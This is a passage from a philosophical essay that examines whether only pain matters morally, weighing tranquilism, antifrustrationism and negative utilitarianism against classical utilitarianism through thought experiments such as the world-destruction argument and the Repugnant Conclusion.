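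He admits that people who rarely have strong cravings, or who often feel euphoric, may find tranquilism less convincing. He also doesn't offer it as a complete moral theory. It ranks experiences, and he allows that goals may matter as well. When parents hold their newborn child, much of the value may lie in what the moment means to them. He suggests that the same feeling would lose much of its appeal if it came from false memories. That may be true, but for tranquilism to be right, the feeling would have to be no better than a contented doze.

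### A pleasure that nobody misses

Even if pleasure feels good in its own right, there might be no moral reason to produce it. On one view, acting morally always means solving a problem, as doctors do when they treat the ill and firefighters do when they put out fires. A lack of pleasure is then a moral problem only if someone is bothered by it.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a version of this view for preferences, which he calls antifrustrationism. He assumes that a world's value depends only on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied. He then argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. A frustrated preference makes the world worse, and satisfying it removes the loss, but creating a new preference and satisfying it adds no value.

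Suppose we secretly give Priya a pill that makes her want a blue doorbell, and then paint her doorbell blue. If every satisfied preference were a gain, we could keep improving her life by creating new preferences and satisfying them. That seems absurd. Antifrustrationism explains why, since it holds that frustrated preferences are bad but that creating and satisfying a preference is no better than never creating it.

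But a hedonist can agree that the pill is pointless, since Priya may get no pleasure from the doorbell. If the new colour delights her every time she comes home, we seem to have done her a small favour. So the example is evidence against valuing satisfied preferences as such, but not much evidence about whether pleasure matters.

Fehige's view applies to pleasure if we combine it with Heathwood's theory that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that someone wants, for its own sake, to be having. Enjoying a peach is then a satisfied desire about a taste. On Fehige's view, creating and satisfying that desire is no gain, so the enjoyment is no gain either. A toothache, by contrast, is a sensation that someone wants not to be having, so it involves a frustrated desire and makes things worse. Together, the two theories imply that pain matters and pleasure doesn't. But if we are more confident that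 enjoying a peach makes an afternoon better than we are in either theory, we have a reason to reject one of them.

In *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, Vinding (2020) puts the problem-solving view in terms of victims. He thinks that suffering has a victim, whereas failing to create a pleasure is at most a victimless crime if its absence troubles nobody.

The boy who sleeps through the ice-cream van is a good test. If his father lets him sleep, the boy has no complaint, and nobody would accuse the father of wronging him. But if the father wakes him and buys him an ice cream, the boy is there to enjoy it. An act can benefit someone even if leaving it undone would have had no victim. (The point about victims has more force when the person who would enjoy the pleasure doesn't yet exist.)

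Suppose two nurseries cost the same and keep babies equally free from distress, both now and later. In one, the babies also laugh at a puppet show every afternoon. If a missing pleasure is never a problem, the babies' welfare gives parents no reason to prefer the nursery with puppets. Supporters of the problem-solving view can't reply that the other babies are a little bored or will develop less well, because the example rules that out. They can consistently accept that the puppets make no difference, but I find that much harder to believe than the claim that parents have no duty to provide them.

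### In what sense could pleasure cancel pain?

According to Vinding, the philosopher Clark Wolf accepts that happiness has positive value and suffering has negative value, but denies that they "cancel one another out" as classical utilitarians usually assume. Wolf thinks pleasure is not a true opposite of suffering and so can't make up for it.

Vinding therefore challenges anyone who thinks pleasure can always outweigh suffering to explain what "outweigh" means and what justifies the claim. He finds little defence of it in Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick or more recent utilitarians. Schopenhauer had made a similar complaint. He wrote that his present well-being could not undo his earlier sufferings, and that if any evil exists at all, the world's good cannot balance it.

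Schopenhauer is right that pleasure can't outweigh pain if outweighing a pain means undoing it. When Omar enjoys a holiday after an hour at the dentist, the hour still hurt. But utilitarians don't need pleasure to undo pain. Sidgwick said that the two annihilate each other "for purposes of ethical calculation", which means only that someone choosing between outcomes can treat equal amounts as balancing. On this reading, the holiday outweighs the dentist if having both is better than having neither.

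Everyone who ranks outcomes sometimes judges one better even though it leaves someone worse off. Suppose a doctor can spare one patient agony by giving another a mild headache. Vinding accepts that worse suffering deserves priority, but he denies that relieving it cancels the lesser pain, which remains "an uncompensated bad" that we allow in order to reduce a greater one. But the headache hurts just as much whether we cause it to relieve agony or to produce joy. If we can call the outcome better when the headache relieves agony, while accepting that the headache is still bad, a utilitarian can do the same when it produces joy.

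The disagreement is over whether the absence of joy can ever be worse than a headache. Vinding replies that utilitarians have more to defend. Both sides believe that some suffering is worse than other suffering, but utilitarians must also believe that greater pleasures are worth bringing about, even when nobody desires them, and that pleasure can be measured against suffering. He thinks these two claims are more controversial than the shared one.

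He is right that utilitarians need the extra claims, but a theory can need fewer claims because it leaves something out. Someone who cared only about physical pain would need no claims about grief, and we wouldn't count that in favour of their view.

Wolf's position also differs from Harnad's. If pleasure is good but can't make up for pain, we should still prefer the nursery with puppets, because the babies there gain something and nobody suffers for it. So even if the cancelling objection succeeds completely, it doesn't prove that only pain matters.

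### Bliss for many

Defenders of the view that pleasure can outweigh pain usually rely on examples. Leuven and Višak offer one against Ryder's painism. They imagine a population in which everyone is neither particularly happy nor suffering. We could give all but one of them a blissful life by causing mild, brief suffering to the remaining person, who would then return to his usual level of welfare. They say that Ryder would have to reject this and leave everyone "muddling on".

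Vinding objects that describing people as muddling on and not particularly happy makes it sound as if something is bothering them. The example becomes much weaker if we say instead that they are perfectly untroubled, and that we would have to make someone suffer to change that. He also offers the reply that it is always wrong to make one person suffer to give others pleasure. And he suggests that a person can be free of suffering and still have a frustrated preference for a blissful life. We might then accept the mild suffering to prevent many frustrated preferences, without supposing that anyone's pleasure makes up for that suffering.

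His complaint about the wording is fair, and it shows how easily "neutral" suggests boredom. But the example also mixes up two questions, because one person pays for everyone else's bliss. We can separate them with two variations:

- Each person gets their own bliss at the price of their own brief headache, and nobody pays for anyone else.
- Everyone gets the bliss and nobody gets a headache.

The rule against hurting one person for another's pleasure doesn't apply to either variation. In the first, the pain-only view still favours leaving everyone untroubled, and in the second, it implies that a lifetime of bliss for everybody would be no improvement. Vinding's rewording helps here too, since it is less shocking to deny that untroubled people need improving. But we can accept that they don't need bliss and still think it would be good for them. And if staying as they are would frustrate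 no preference, his point about preferences gives us no reason to choose the bliss either.

Ryder needn't accept the pain-only verdict on the second variation. Leuven and Višak report that he treats minimising pain and maximising pleasure as, on the face of it, the same activity, and prioritises preventing pain only when the two compete. So he could welcome bliss that leaves nobody worse off.

### A world of pleasure zombies

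Harnad is more uncompromising. His "pleasure zombies" have only good feelings, unlike the zombies usually discussed in philosophy, which behave as we do but feel nothing. In a passage that Ng quotes, Harnad writes that what happens in the pleasure zombies' world is "as morally irrelevant" as what happens in a world of rocks.

Ng answers that he would strongly prefer being a pleasure zombie to being a rock or a zombie that feels nothing. As a pleasure zombie, he would also want more pleasure, as long as nobody else was worse off. His pleasure would matter to him, so he thinks it should matter morally to a society of zombies that included him.

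A defender of Harnad might object that if Ng, as a zombie, wanted more pleasure and its absence bothered him, he would be suffering and so would no longer be a pleasure zombie. Gloor's distinction between kinds of desire answers this. We want some things because a craving bothers us, and others because we have thought about what we would like. A zombie could want more pleasure on reflection without being bothered by its absence, as a contented diner might choose the better of two desserts.

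Ryder has imagined similar beings, which Leuven and Višak describe as aliens who have emotions and thoughts but never feel pain or distress, and who perhaps rely on buzzers and flashing red lights to warn them of danger. Because such beings are conceivable, he prefers to base moral concern on "painience", the capacity to feel pain, rather than on sentience. Leuven and Višak doubt that such aliens are possible. They argue that a conscious being prefers some experiences to others and can suffer when it doesn't get what it prefers. If so, Harnad's world of pleasure zombies could never exist, and his claim about it would have no practical consequences. But an unmet preference needn't cause suffering. Someone who loves both jazz and blues may prefer jazz and still have a wonderful evening at a blues club.

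Philosophers have argued more about beings at the other extreme, which are conscious but feel neither good nor bad. David Chalmers calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he holds that a being must be conscious to matter morally for its own sake, but doesn't need to feel pleasure or suffering. He has said elsewhere that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

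Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for our convenience, though nothing is good or bad for a rainforest. He asks us to imagine the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it is indifferent to everything, even its own survival. We can't benefit the Blob by bringing it red things or harm it by taking them away. He concludes that nothing can be good or bad for the Blob, because nothing matters to it.

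Smithies supports this with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, about a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on or from the thought of it. His disposition explains what he does, but it gives him no reason to do it. Smithies argues that our desires give us reasons only because they dispose us to feel pleased about what we desire. On this view, a being that can't feel pleased or displeased about anything has no welfare, and he thinks only beings with welfare have moral status.

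If the Blob began to take delight in red things but still couldn't suffer, then on Smithies' account we could do something good for it, because its experiences could please it. The argument that excludes Vulcans therefore includes pleasure zombies. Chalmers would include them too, since they are conscious. Smithies' official theory also counts displeasure, and he says that a creature with only painful experiences would be better off not existing. But one statement of his conclusion, taken literally, requires a capacity for pleasure. This would exclude a creature that could only suffer, which is the opposite of Harnad's view.

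Harnad could grant that pleasure zombies have moral status and say that we have no way to harm them, or he could say that only displeasure gives anyone a reason to act. But if Quinn's man were delighted whenever a radio came on, his habit of turning radios on would make sense even if silent radios didn't upset him.

### Ten trillion units of pleasure

Ng presses the same point with numbers. He compares two lives, and for simplicity leaves out any effects on other people or on the future:

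| | Pain | Pleasure | Pleasure minus pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 100 | 1 | −99 |
| Life B | 101 | 10,000,000,000,000 | 9,999,999,999,899 |

On Harnad's view, A is morally better because it contains less pain. Ng says that he and most people would choose B without hesitation, whether for themselves, for another person or for a whole society in which everyone had the same life. Ng's totals already include any pain from being deprived of pleasure, so Harnad can't explain this preference by saying that people in A would miss what they lack.

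Ng's cup of coffee gave 200 units of mild pleasure in 50 seconds. At that rate, ten trillion units would take 50 billion cups, or about 79,000 years of drinking coffee nonstop. One unit of pain on the same scale is a barely noticeable discomfort that lasts about half a second.

If one unit of pain counts as much as λ units of pleasure, B is better whenever

$$10^{13} - 101\lambda > 1 - 100\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda < 10^{13} - 1$$

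So even someone who thought pain was a billion times as important as pleasure would still choose B. The case is a strong argument against ignoring pleasure, but it doesn't support Ng's view that the two count equally.

The pain-only view ranks A above B even if B's extra half-second of discomfort brings only one delightful afternoon. We can easily imagine such an afternoon, so a supporter of Harnad can't dismiss our reactions to the case by saying that nobody can imagine ten trillion units of anything. A tranquilist has a better reply. If A's 100 units of pain include all its cravings, and the rest of that life is perfectly content, then B adds one more moment of disturbance and nothing that A needed. This reply is only as convincing as the claim that nothing can be better than contentment.

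### Lashes for yourself

Harnad's own example makes his position harder to defend. If he can reasonably accept lashes in exchange for orgasms, the pleasure must give him a strong enough reason to justify some pain. Yet he holds that pleasure has no moral weight unless its absence hurts.

The two claims conflict when someone else can help or hinder the choice. Ann wants to go for her cold swim, which will give her 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, and she asks Ben for a lift to the beach. If only her pain matters morally, and she won't mind staying at home, Ben would do better to lie and say his car has broken down, which is a strange way to care about her.

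Harnad could say that Ann has a right to decide for herself and that Ben shouldn't deceive her. This explains why Ben shouldn't interfere, but not why driving her is kind. On the pain-only view, he is helping her do something that makes matters morally worse.

Or Harnad could say that people accept pain for pleasure only because they would suffer from turning the pleasure down. Even David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, says in an exchange on the website HedWeb that, like most people, he would accept a trivial itch or a pinprick for a lifetime of bliss. Refusing might lead to years of regret, but the bliss would still look worth a pinprick if we imagine that anyone who refused would immediately forget the offer.

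One could also separate prudence from morality entirely, so that Ann's pleasure gives reasons only to her. We do sometimes ignore what people enjoy, for instance when they enjoy cruelty, but Ann's swim hurts nobody else. The obvious explanation of why her pain matters to Ben is that it matters to her, and her pleasure matters to her too. Harnad needs some difference between pain and pleasure, and he has to get it from arguments like Gloor's or Fehige's.

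Vinding gives Harnad a milder reading, grouping him with Ryder as someone who thinks pleasure can outweigh suffering within one life but not between lives. This would remove the conflict, because Ben could count Ann's pleasure in favour of her own swim. But it doesn't fit what Harnad wrote. Harnad regards a pleasure zombie's pleasure as morally irrelevant even though nobody else suffers for it.

### Ways to put pain first without ignoring pleasure

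People who think pleasure matters may still think that pain deserves more attention. Suppose Kofi, a hospital volunteer, has one free hour. He can sit with Mrs Lund and spare her 4 units of pain, or play the piano for Mr Reyes, who already feels fine, and give him 6 units of pleasure. Many of us would send Kofi to Mrs Lund, and we could have several reasons.

We might give pain extra weight. If each unit of pain counts double, helping Mrs Lund is worth 8 and playing for Mr Reyes is worth 6. But if the music gave Mr Reyes 9 units of pleasure, Kofi should play, because enough pleasure can still outweigh pain.

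We might instead think that relieving pain is more urgent. On this view, the outcome with the music could be better, but Mrs Lund would still have a stronger claim on Kofi's help. Popper seems to have meant something like this when he wrote that suffering calls directly for help. Urgency affects what we owe to one another, so it doesn't affect choices within one life. Mrs Lund could reasonably put up with 4 units of pain to hear the music herself.

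Ng would send Kofi to Mrs Lund only if her pain had further effects. If it would keep her awake and reduce her welfare tomorrow by another 3 units, relieving it is worth 7. Because pain often has such effects, he is willing to support legal rights against the infliction of pain that hold largely, though not totally, regardless of short-term gains and losses. If Mrs Lund would sleep well anyway and her pain had no other effects, he should tell Kofi to play the piano. Anyone who still prefers to help her in that case must have a reason besides the later effects of her pain.

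Ng would say that such people are applying a good practical rule to a case where it no longer holds. But his opponents can explain his intuitions in the same way. If pleasure usually relieves our troubles, as Gloor thinks, we may have learned to value it even when we have no troubles to relieve. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows which side was misled.

Surveys can at least show how common these attitudes are. In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. They therefore gave suffering more weight but thought enough happiness could outweigh it, which conflicts with the view that only pain matters.

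We can't tell from an average like this which of the weaker views people hold. Someone who says it takes two happy people to balance one unhappy person may believe that suffering counts double. Or she may count every unit of pleasure and pain equally but picture the unhappy person in torment and the happy ones having a pleasant day, even if the researchers describe the feelings as equally strong.

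Vinding quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said in a 2018 interview that it is widely accepted that society should try to reduce suffering, but very controversial whether it should intervene to make people happier. Vinding takes this as a sign that the value of increasing pleasure is itself in doubt. But people may welcome happiness and still not want a government to be in charge of it.

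## What does a pain-only morality say about creating and ending lives?

Most of the cases so far involved people who exist whatever anyone decides. But parents deciding whether to have a child, or governments planning for later centuries, also affect who will exist. Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes that contain different people, or different numbers of them. If only pain matters, the comparison is very simple, but it is open to what Knutsson calls the most common argument against negative utilitarianism (*The world destruction argument*, 2019).

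### Why no world beats an empty one

Suppose Elif and Jonas are thinking of having a daughter and know how her life would go. She would have eighty delightful years, with 1,000,000 units of pleasure, and feel one pinprick, with 1 unit of pain. Her birth would not change how much pain anyone else feels. If we judge outcomes by total pain alone, her birth makes the world worse by 1 unit. Raising her pleasure to a trillion units would not change this result, because only pain is counted.

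With N for each person's pain, as before, the value of an outcome is

$$V = -\sum_i N_i$$

Nobody can feel less than zero pain, so each new life either lowers V or leaves it unchanged. An empty world scores 0, and no world can score higher. A world of people who feel only joy also scores 0, which fits Harnad's remark that a world of pleasure zombies matters no more than a world of rocks.

The same reasoning applies to ending lives. We cannot change past pain, so only future pain can make one outcome better than another. If every sentient being died painlessly now and none ever came into existence again, there would be no future pain. Any future with even slight pain would be worse, so on this view no outcome could be better than such an extinction.

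So far this is only a ranking of outcomes. It implies a duty if we add, as negative utilitarians do, that people should always bring about the best outcome they can.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in 1955 against his own theory, which held that goods can't make up for some evils. R. N. Smart published the best-known version in English in 1958. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people now alive are certain to suffer before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would surely call this wicked. He said ordinary utilitarians can explain why it is wicked by pointing to the happiness in the lives the weapon would destroy.

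Smart drew similar conclusions about single deaths. If only suffering matters, killing someone painlessly benefits the victim. The grief of friends and the chaos of a society with no rule against murder would count against it, but he suggested that the state could prevent the chaos by licensing killings. On this view, even a quick stab in the back would benefit most people, because the toothaches and illnesses ahead of them add up to more suffering than the stabbing would cause.

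Popper might have answered that his other two principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, forbid the ruler to use the weapon. Smart replied that we should resist even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that this reason doesn't apply if everyone is dead.

Ng objects to Harnad by asking whether, if minimising pain is all that matters, it would be best to destroy the whole world in an instant. Every pleasure would vanish too, but Harnad can't count that as a loss.

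Ord objects that, on a negative utilitarian view, your mother's death is roughly as good as ending all her suffering and letting her live on in constant bliss. He adds that the best health service would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

Vinding answers Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He says that an early death adds nothing positive and is at most less bad than the alternative, and even then only if we ignore the good a person does for others, which may far outweigh the pain in her own life. Murder can also terrify the victim. On health care, he thinks negative utilitarians should look to Belgium and the Netherlands, which allow a wide range of painkilling drugs and voluntary euthanasia.

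This is a good answer about health policy, but it doesn't help with a man like Walter, a recluse who dies in his sleep at seventy. Nobody depends on him or will miss him. He would otherwise have had ten more years of contented birdwatching and a few colds. If only pain matters, it is better that he dies at seventy than at eighty, because he avoids the colds. We can find that hard to believe even if nobody would recommend murder.

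Other practical replies concern the end of the world. David Pearce's *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005) argues that planning the extinction of all sentient life would cause distress and the plan would fail, so a sensible negative utilitarian should oppose it. Knutsson adds that if only humans died out, there would be room for more wild animals to suffer and nobody left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer might evolve again.

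These are strong reasons for a negative utilitarian in the real world to reject such schemes. But they depend on the facts, and a negative utilitarian who relies on them must still accept that Smart's ruler, whose weapon is painless and certain to work, should use it if nothing sentient would ever evolve again.

### Killing everyone to make room for happier people

Knutsson mainly replies that classical utilitarianism has implications at least as bad. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "Replacement Argument", according to which a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson says that philosophers have barely mentioned Jamieson's argument since, though they still cite Smart's objection.

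Suppose the world's population is 1,000 people on an island paradise. Each has 100 units of pleasure ahead and no pain, for a total of 100,000. Someone can kill them all instantly and replace them with 1,000 new people who will have 101 units each. The new total would be 101,000, so a classical utilitarian must say that killing the islanders is morally required.

Total pain is zero in both outcomes, so a negative utilitarian may kill and replace the islanders but doesn't have to. Killing them without replacing them would be equally permissible. The theories disagree more sharply if each new person would have 120 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Net welfare would still rise, from 100,000 to 110,000, but total pain would rise from 0 to 10,000, so a classical utilitarian would have to kill the islanders and a negative utilitarian would have to spare them.

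Classical utilitarians might even have to favour extinction without replacement, if the future would contain more pain than pleasure. How likely that is depends partly on how animals fare, and experts disagree widely about this. Knutsson cites two who scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave a score of 3 and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. This disagreement matters a great deal because American farms produced nearly nine billion of these chickens in 2007, as Mogensen (2022) notes in *The weight of suffering*.

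Knutsson thinks that killing everyone to reduce suffering would be less objectionable than killing them to create happier people. We generally find killing easiest to accept when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Making new people happy doesn't seem to be a good enough reason to kill. He is right about that, but his examples give little support to the killing Smart's ruler would do. The vet relieves the animal that dies, and the officer shoots someone who is about to harm others. The ruler would kill billions of innocent people, many of whom face only ordinary troubles and would much rather live.

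The ruler's act is still wicked despite this reply, and Knutsson claims only that its wickedness gives us no reason to choose classical over negative utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people even for the best results can reject both theories. But the reply works well against Ng, who uses Smart's objection while holding that we should maximise net welfare.

Knutsson focuses on killing because people who raise the objection usually portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics, but we can also ask about extinction without killing. Suppose that an asteroid nobody has noticed will either hit the Earth tonight, ending all sentient life before anyone feels anything, or narrowly miss. If it misses, a thousand generations will live joyfully, with only an occasional headache. If only pain matters, we should hope that it hits, whereas a classical utilitarian should hope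 that it misses. So even if the two theories have equally bad implications about killing, this case still counts against ignoring pleasure.

Knutsson would question whether these lives are joyful. He goes further than the tranquilists and says that nobody has ever had an experience better than neutral. If he called a spa visit pleasant, he would mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. After major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief. When other people say they have positive experiences, he thinks they are choosing a different label, and he isn't sure what more can be said. But if only the labels differ, those people can keep theirs and still ask whether it would be just as good if nobody ever again had the experiences they call positive.

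### A world that ends over a pinprick

Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, raises a harder version of the objection. He asks whether it would be better if life had never arisen, even if the only unpleasant experience in its whole history were going to be a pinprick. He thinks almost everyone would take a "yes" as proof that the theory is absurd. Negative utilitarians could reply that a pinprick is too mild to count as suffering, but this seems ad hoc to him, since they would have to say where real suffering begins.

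He then applies the same argument to classical utilitarianism. Suppose the future holds exactly a quadrillion units of pleasure and a quadrillion units of pain. Its net welfare is zero, so it is neither better nor worse than extinction. If we add one pinprick, the total falls to −1, and classical utilitarianism implies that anyone who could end the world painlessly ought to do so. Vinding concludes that the argument counts against every theory on which only good and bad experiences matter, rather than against treating pleasure and pain differently.

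The two cases are less alike than they seem. In the balanced world, a quadrillion units of pain already offset the pleasure, so a pinprick is enough to tip the balance. Any theory that ranks outcomes precisely will have such tipping points. In Pearce's first case, all the joy in history counts for nothing, and one tiny pain decides the matter alone. The reply shows that classical utilitarians can't dismiss a theory just because it lets a pinprick decide the fate of the world. But on this reply, a negative utilitarian would still give up a paradise to avoid a pinprick.

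In Ord's version of the pinprick argument, people live in a utopia of love and excitement. One of them pricks her thumb on a rose thorn, but she finds that the smell of the rose has already made up for it. To prevent the pinprick, a negative utilitarian would reduce everyone to a life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Ord objects that this would be far worse for everyone, including the woman who pricked her thumb.

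Vinding suspects that status quo bias influences our reaction, because we picture the utopia as already existing. The other outcome then looks like a loss, and in real life people suffer from losses. He asks us to imagine instead that nobody exists yet, and that we can create either a blissful world with some suffering or a world of perfectly untroubled people. He doesn't find it clear that choosing the untroubled world would be wrong, since nobody there would suffer or miss the bliss.

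We can fairly ask what we would think if we started from nothing. But creating the untroubled people might be permissible and still produce the less good world.

Ord thinks his best argument against negative utilitarianism is that the view can require us to prevent what is good for everyone. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on well-being. Each person would gain 5 units of well-being. But if suffering has ten times the moral weight of happiness, the exchange scores 10 − 50 = −40, and we should prevent it.

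Vinding answers that people who give suffering extra weight can measure feelings by their intensity instead. They can say that suffering of a given intensity harms a person more than happiness of the same intensity benefits them. On this view, an exchange that is bad overall is not good for the people who make it. This answer works for those who merely give pain extra weight, but Harnad can't use it, because he counts his own pleasure as part of his welfare and yet gives it no moral weight.

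### What else might be bad about the end of the world

Vinding's other reply is that destroying the world would not only prevent pain but also cut lives short, violate rights, frustrate people's plans and wishes, and destroy hard-won knowledge. Someone who counts these as bad in themselves can condemn the ruler without saying that pleasure can ever make up for pain. These harms might also explain why destroying a paradise seems so much worse than not creating one, since people who never exist have no plans to frustrate.

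Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism in a similar way. To avoid a duty to end all sentient life, it bases the theory on needs, including the need not to suffer, instead of on pleasure and pain.

This kind of reply gives up the claim that only pain matters, because it implies that a painless death nobody notices can be bad if it frustrates a wish to go on living. Harnad can't accept that something nobody feels can be bad, because he thinks only what sentient beings feel matters.

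It may also fail to stop the ruler if we simply add the new bads to the pain and minimise the total. Suppose the premature death of each of the eight billion people now alive is as bad as 1,000 units of pain, so that using the weapon does 8 trillion units of harm. Suppose also that each future person would add 100 units of pain and frustration. If there would be more than 80 billion future people, letting humanity continue does more harm than ending it. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, which is more than 10¹⁷ times that number.

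To be sure of stopping the ruler, we need a different kind of principle, such as a right not to be killed that holds even when killing would reduce total harm. Vinding notes that many people who give suffering priority also accept such rights. Someone could then say that extinction would be the best outcome but that nobody may bring it about by killing. "Only pain matters" would still be a theory of which outcomes are better, but no longer the whole of morality. This rule doesn't apply to the asteroid, however, because an asteroid can't violate anyone's rights.

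### Vast numbers of lives barely worth living

Classical utilitarians also have problems with large populations. The best known is that their view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there must be some much larger population that would be better, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes this from Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

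The conclusion follows from simple multiplication. In the table, everyone in world A has an excellent life, and everyone in world Z has a life with only slightly more pleasure than pain:

| | World A | World Z |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 20 trillion |
| Pleasure per person | 1,010 | 11 |
| Pain per person | 10 | 10 |
| Net welfare per person | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total net welfare | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
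| Total pain | 100 billion | 200 trillion |

Z has twice as much net welfare, so it is better by the classical sum. However good we make the lives in A, we can always add enough people to Z to make its total larger.

A negative utilitarian prefers A, because Z contains 2,000 times as much pain. Adding more people to Z only makes it worse. If nobody in A felt any pain, no population, however large, could be better than A. Parfit's wording requires the Repugnant Conclusion to hold for every excellent population, so on this view it is false.

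But this is an awkward way to escape the conclusion. Mogensen reports that Parfit later imagined Z as a population of animals with slight pleasures, like those of lizards basking in the sun. If these lizards felt no pain, their world would contain less pain than world A, where each person has 10 units. A negative utilitarian would then have to rank the lizards' world above one with ten billion people living excellent lives. The ranking would be the same if there were only one lizard, or none. Someone who finds it repugnant to replace A with a vast number of drab lives is unlikely to find an empty planet a more acceptable replacement.

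### Enough mild misery to outweigh agony

In *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), Mulgan points out a mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion. The classical sum implies that a world with enough people whose lives fall just short of being worth living is worse than a world of ten billion people in constant agony.

Minimising total pain has the same implication, and it takes fewer people to get there. Suppose a life of agony contains 1,000,000 units of pain and no pleasure, and a life almost worth living contains 11 units of pain and 10 of pleasure:

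| | People | Total net welfare | Total pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of agony | 10 billion | −10 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion |
| Lives almost worth living | 1 quadrillion | −1 quadrillion | 11 quadrillion |
| Wonderful lives (1,000 pleasure, 11 pain) | 1 quadrillion | 989 quadrillion | 11 quadrillion |

The agony is still by far the worst of these on the classical sum. Each life almost worth living adds only −1 to that sum, so it would take more than 10 quadrillion of them to be worse than the agony. But each adds 11 to total pain, so one quadrillion of them is already worse on that measure.

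The last row is more troubling. The people in it have wonderful lives with a few minor pains, but their world contains just as much total pain as the one in the row above. So a negative utilitarian who adds up pains must judge a quadrillion wonderful lives worse than ten billion lives of agony. The classical sum doesn't imply this. Ryder can also avoid it by refusing to add up pains across individuals, since nobody in the wonderful world suffers nearly as much as the people in agony.

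Mogensen mentions three economists and philosophers, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who can't see what is wrong with the reverse conclusion. If mild misery is bad for each person who has it, perhaps enough of it could be worse than anything.

Mulgan uses the mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion against people who defend that conclusion by saying that lives in Z are better than they sound. If a life has to be quite pleasant to be worth living, then a life just below that level is quite pleasant too. That makes it even harder to believe that a vast number of such lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

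Ord recommends critical-level utilitarianism to people who doubt that it is good to create happy lives, but the view has the same problem. On this theory, a new life makes the world better only if its net welfare is above some positive level. If the level is 5, each life in Z counts as 1 − 5 = −4, and Z is no longer better than A. But a life with a net welfare of 4 counts as −1, even though it is worth living. Twenty quadrillion of these lives would total −20 quadrillion, which is about twice as bad as the ten billion lives of agony.

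Ord still has a point about why negative utilitarianism attracts people. If we would rather relieve someone's misery than create a happy person, the reason may be that only the miserable person already exists. Vinding instead suggests that we feel no urgency about creating happy people because happiness matters less than suffering. We can test these explanations by considering happiness for people who already exist. Someone who would gladly give an untroubled friend a wonderful afternoon, but feels no pressure to create people who would enjoy one, seems to be moved by the difference between existing and possible people.

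### Torture plus a great many small pleasures

The classical sum looks worst when the larger population includes people in agony. Suppose we can have either world A, with its ten billion excellent lives, or a world that combines ten billion lives of agony with 11 quadrillion lives barely worth living. The second world scores

$$-10 \text{ quadrillion} + 11 \text{ quadrillion} = 1 \text{ quadrillion}$$

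which is 100 times the score of world A. Each person with a barely good life has a net welfare of just 1, and for the sake of these tiny balances a classical utilitarian must accept ten billion lives of torture and give up every excellent one. Vinding calls a result of this kind the "Very Repugnant Conclusion" and complains that Ord never mentions it when he compares the two theories.

He is right that it belongs in the comparison. A negative utilitarian can easily prefer world A, which contains 100 billion units of pain, to a world with over 10 quadrillion. Merely giving pain extra weight doesn't avoid the conclusion. If pain counts a thousand times as much as pleasure, roughly a thousand times as many extra lives, each with a little pleasure and no pain, would still outweigh the torture.

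People who think pleasure matters can also prefer world A. Someone who puts the worst-off first would choose it, and so would someone who thinks no amount of mild pleasure can make up for torture. Both can still say that a joyful world without pain is better than an empty one. Mogensen gives a proof that supports a view like the second, using assumptions many people find plausible.

### Populations that can't be ranked

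Harnad called pleasure and pain incommensurable. If he meant that neither can be ranked against the other, there is another way to avoid some of these conclusions. Suppose we can add up pleasures and add up pains, but can't weigh one total against the other. The natural rule is then that one outcome is better than another if it has more pleasure and no more pain, or less pain and no less pleasure. If one outcome has more of both, neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.

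World Z has more pleasure than world A, 220 trillion units against about 10 trillion, but it also has more pain. So Z isn't better than A, and we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. For the same reason, the world of torture and barely good lives isn't better than A. An empty world no longer ranks highest, because a world with joy and no pain is better than an empty one.

But we also lose judgements that most people wanted to keep. A isn't better than Z, or better than the world with the torture. If Elif and Jonas's daughter would have a million units of pleasure and one pinprick, her birth would make the world neither better nor worse. Doubling her pleasure would make her life better, but her birth still wouldn't make the world better. The ruler would learn only that human survival brings more pleasure and more pain than extinction. If he cares only about outcomes, he has no duty to use the weapon,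 but also no reason not to use it.

The rule doesn't even block every unwelcome conclusion. Imagine that one world has 10 billion lives of agony, with 10 quadrillion units of pain in all, and another has 20 quadrillion lives with 1 unit of pain each. Neither world contains any pleasure, so we can rank them by pain alone, and the second is worse because it contains twice as much. To avoid this conclusion, we would also have to deny that different people's pains add up.

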